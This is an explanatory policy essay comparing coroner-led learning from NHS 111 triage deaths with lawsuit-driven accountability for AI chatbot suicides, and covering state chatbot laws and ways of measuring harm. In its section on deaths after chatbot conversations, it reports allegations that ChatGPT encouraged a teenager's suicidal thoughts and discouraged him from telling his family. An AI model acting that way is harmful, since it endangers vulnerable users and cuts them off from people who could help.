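A health service has to answer publicly for some of its worst triage failures, while an AI company is held accountable mainly through lawsuits. When someone dies after ringing NHS 111, investigators can listen to a recording of the call, and a coroner can require a written reply from the organisation responsible. A conversation with an assistant usually leaves a transcript too, but relatives may not know it exists.

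### How telephone services learn from failure

NHS 111 providers record calls and routinely audit a sample, so they can find mistakes before anyone comes to harm. Staff also report incidents that turn out not to have affected care. For example, after one of the deaths described below, the ambulance crew reported a faulty device, and an audit found that the fault had not affected the care they gave.

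*Thematic analysis of Prevention of Future Death reports for suicide* (2024) explains that every suspected suicide in England and Wales leads to an inquest. If the evidence suggests a risk of further deaths, the coroner must report it to an organisation that can reduce the risk. The coroner cannot order changes, but the organisation has 56 days to set out what it will do or explain why it will do nothing.

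NHS England has changed its rules for suicidal callers several times. Anyone who reports a suicide attempt or active suicidal intent now gets at least a Category 3 ambulance, which has a two-hour target. In 2019, NHS England told services that a clinician should urgently review these calls, and added a code to help dispatch staff spot them. Under guidance issued in 2021 and widened in 2023, a clinician should review the call within 30 minutes, and a call not reviewed within 40 minutes moves up to Category 2.

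### One death, from the call to the official reply

Jardine Williams, a 29-year-old mental health nurse, rang 999 on 24 March 2025. She told the call handler that she had suicidal thoughts, a plan and an intention to carry it out. The handler used NHS Pathways, which NHS 111 also uses. The two deadlines below follow from the national rules. The other times come from the coroner's report, *Jardine Williams (1)* (Cousins, 2026).

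| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:16 | Williams rings 999 and gets a Category 3 ambulance |
| 17:40 | The call reaches an out-of-hours provider for a clinician to ring back |
| 17:56 | Deadline for moving an unreviewed call up to Category 2 |
| 18:14–18:54 | The provider tries to reach her four times |
| 19:16 | Two-hour target for the ambulance |
| 20:58 | The ambulance arrives, too late |

The coroner could not determine whether an earlier ambulance would have changed the outcome. He had heard that NHS Pathways contained no question about how soon a caller meant to act, and he asked NHS England to address this.

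NHS England (2026) replied that the question "do you feel you are going to do that now?" does exist. It had not heard the recording, so it could not tell whether the handler had asked it. A "yes" leads to a Category 3 ambulance, which Williams already had, so asking would not by itself have brought help sooner, though it would have given a clinician more information.

The ambulance service's own account revealed a different error, which was passing the call to the out-of-hours provider even though suicide-related calls did not meet the criteria for a transfer. The service has since changed its dispatch system so that an unreviewed call moves up automatically. This is a good kind of fix because it does not depend on busy staff noticing a deadline. NHS England's letter does not date the change, so the inquest may not have caused it. NHS England planned no further change to NHS Pathways, but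 promised to review how the ambulance service handles such calls.

Another inquest led to no national change. *Hollie Loraine* (Place, 2026) reports on the death of a 27-year-old woman who had told an NHS 111 handler that she was suicidal. The handler arranged an ambulance and ended the call after nine minutes. A clinician rang back three times without an answer. The ambulance crew arrived 46 minutes after the call ended but could not revive her.

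The coroner was concerned that NHS Pathways gave handlers no guidance on whether to stay on the line. NHS England (2026) replied that handlers learn in training that they may sometimes need to stay. It left the decision to each ambulance service because only the service can see how many other callers are waiting, whereas an AI assistant could keep talking for all 46 minutes.

Coroners had raised concerns about NHS Pathways before, so a public warning evidently does not guarantee a remedy. In *James Masheter*, Bisset (2025) called the software's options for mental health calls limited, after a man died before an ambulance reached him. He too was assigned a Category 3 response, according to NHS England (2025). HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 coroners' reports since 2015 that raised safety concerns about NHS Pathways.

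These coroners' reports also do not show how often triage fails. *A network and thematic analysis* (2026) found that the number of reports on mental health deaths rose from 2013 to a peak in 2021 and then fell. Coroners in some areas consistently issued more than those in others, which may reflect their habits as much as the safety of local services.

### Deaths after conversations with assistants

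Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had told nobody but ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, died by suicide in February 2025. Her conversations with it came to light by chance months later, when her best friend asked to see her laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages, which the family shared with NPR. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line.

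Laura Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to recognise signs of risk and connect people with local crisis services. That describes how the product should behave but does not explain what happened in this case. The parents chose not to sue, so no court will test either account.

Other families have gone to court. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, because an assistant can repeatedly recommend help and also write harmful things.

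Many more suits have followed. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes where the litigation stood in October 2026.

| Who is suing OpenAI | Main allegation | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People represented by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers | ChatGPT harmed them or a relative | A dozen earlier suits, many now coordinated in one California proceeding, and four new ones |
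| Florida | Similar to the other states' | Filed in June |
| Eight other states | OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe | Filed separately on 14 October |

One of the four new private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, because their main charge is about what OpenAI told the public.

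No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused a death, although politicians sometimes speak as if one had. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the governor described a chatbot as "actively encouraging" a California teenager to end his life. A trial could establish whether that is true, but a settlement probably would not, and it might keep the company's internal documents private.

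### Why these cases cannot give a rate of harm

A lawsuit happens only if a family finds the conversation, suspects the assistant and gets a lawyer. Counting lawsuits therefore misses families like Rottenberg's, as well as everyone an assistant helped.

Some deaths would also follow conversations by coincidence. Suppose an assistant has a billion users and 9 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, roughly the world average. About 90,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the assistant had no effect. If the assistant changed the risk by 1%, there would be 900 more or fewer deaths a year, and a few dozen lawsuits can't show whether it raised or lowered the risk.

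The cases are still worth studying for how a conversation went wrong, much as the Copenhagen researchers learned from recordings of missed emergencies.

### What state laws require

The United States has no federal law on chatbot safety, so states have written their own. LaCasse counts 12 that had passed some kind of law by July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 bills in 37 states. California's and New York's laws show how much depends on the definition of a chatbot.

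| Law | In force | Does it cover general-purpose assistants? | Duty in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Probably some | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Probably some, if they admit children | If a child is at imminent risk, alert a linked parent or offer a direct route to a crisis line |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | Probably not, in most cases | Try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user |
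| New York law on minors | January 2027 | Yes | None of its own, but it bans content that promotes suicide |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Companies must have a protocol to stop these chatbots producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

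A chatbot can fall under this definition without being sold as a companion. Writing for a law firm in *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. That seems right for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, because the exemption for productivity tools covers only those with no other use. But a court could disagree.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They have to state how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many people received them or what happened next. A high number could mean that a system detects crises well, that many of its users are in crisis, or that it issues referrals to people who don't need them, such as someone writing a sad story.

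California's newer law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine and protects children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. But the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets a company respond to a credible and imminent threat by either notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The company should not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes such a check for its own parental alerts.

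SB 1119 also comes closest to the way telephone services learn:

- If the company has sent such an alert, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.
- Outsiders must be able to report incidents to the company, and from 2028 to the state's attorney general.
- Large companies need an independent child safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that.

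The auditors will mostly check whether a company follows its policies. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. A June draft would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), but the enacted law omits this.

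New York's companion law is narrower. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. The definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems designed to simulate a human relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotions. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could argue that the law doesn't cover their products.

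The state's new law on minors, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), closes that gap for younger users. It covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, and exempts work tools only if they cannot discuss anything but work. It bans 12 kinds of feature unless the company has established that the user is an adult.

Two of those bans could make escalation harder. They bar an assistant from asking a minor unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response, and from using health information the minor disclosed in an earlier session. Asking "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" after a hopeless message is probably a direct response. But if a 16-year-old described a crisis on Monday and came back on Wednesday for help with homework, the assistant apparently could not ask how they were. California avoids this problem because its limits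 on memory exempt information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general could clarify this in rules issued under the law.

### Where the medical regulators stand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software based on its maker's intended use. FDA material defines a digital mental health device as one intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The agency's slides give the examples of an app that offers motivational tips, which is not a device, and one that provides behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, which it regulates (FDA, 2025).

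A general-purpose assistant makes no such medical claim, so it normally falls outside these rules. When the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the chair said they would not focus on broadly available tools, according to the FDA's summary (2025). The agency issued guidance on wellness products in January 2026, but CRS's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI.

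In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked how to monitor the devices once they are in use. The paper creates no duties. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from intended purpose. Its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose and it does enough to serve that purpose. ChatGPT would probably not count as a medical device as long as OpenAI presents it as a general tool.

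Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. This is a strong objection to judging a product by what its maker intended, because that test will nearly always miss unplanned uses. The result is a gap in reporting, since the maker of a regulated device must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, but OpenAI has no such duty for ChatGPT.

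A duty to report serious incidents could apply to AI assistants without the rest of the medical device rules. Regulating every assistant as a medical device would be clumsy, since most conversations have nothing to do with health.

### What a real safety rate would need

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many people were at risk and how many of them were harmed. Different organisations hold these two counts, and nobody routinely combines them.

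| Information needed | Who holds it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many people disclosed suicidal thoughts, and how serious these were | AI companies | A shared definition, and counts of people instead of messages |
| What the assistant replied | AI companies | Access for independent reviewers |
| Whether the person contacted a service | Crisis lines and clinics | A link to the conversation |
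| Emergency visits, suicide attempts and deaths | Health services and death registers | A link to the user's account |

Sexton and colleagues could calculate error rates for NHS 111 because they had both the calls and the hospital records. An AI company with similar data could not tell from its error rate which outcomes the assistant had caused, because people who disclose suicidal thoughts are already at higher risk. Researchers would need to compare groups of users, for example those who happened to receive different versions of a reply.

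Deaths are so rare that detecting a reduction would take a very large study. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people who disclose suicidal thoughts die by suicide in the following month. A study would need about 3.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8. Emergency visits for self-harm are more common, so they are more practical to study. If 500 in every 100,000 people had such a visit, about 70,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 400 with the same probability.

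### The privacy objection

Linking conversations to medical records requires identifying people who may have confided in an assistant because it did not know them. A leak could reveal a person's suicidal thoughts to an employer or a violent partner, and a court might order a company to hand over its records. Some people would also say less if they knew researchers might read what they wrote, which would make the data less complete.

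This is a good reason to limit collection, but it does not rule out measuring outcomes. Adults could agree to take part while they are well, and an independent body could match the records and publish only totals. Volunteers would differ from other users, so the rate would be approximate. SB 243 instead bars any personal identifiers from companies' reports, which protects users but also prevents the state from learning from the reports whether anyone reached help.

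Reviewing conversations after a death raises fewer privacy problems and could start much sooner. An independent clinician could read the conversation with the family's consent or a coroner's authority, as investigators now listen to a recorded call. The dead person may not have wanted relatives to see it, so the clinician could report what the assistant did without releasing the transcript. The company would then have a fixed time to reply publicly, as NHS England does.
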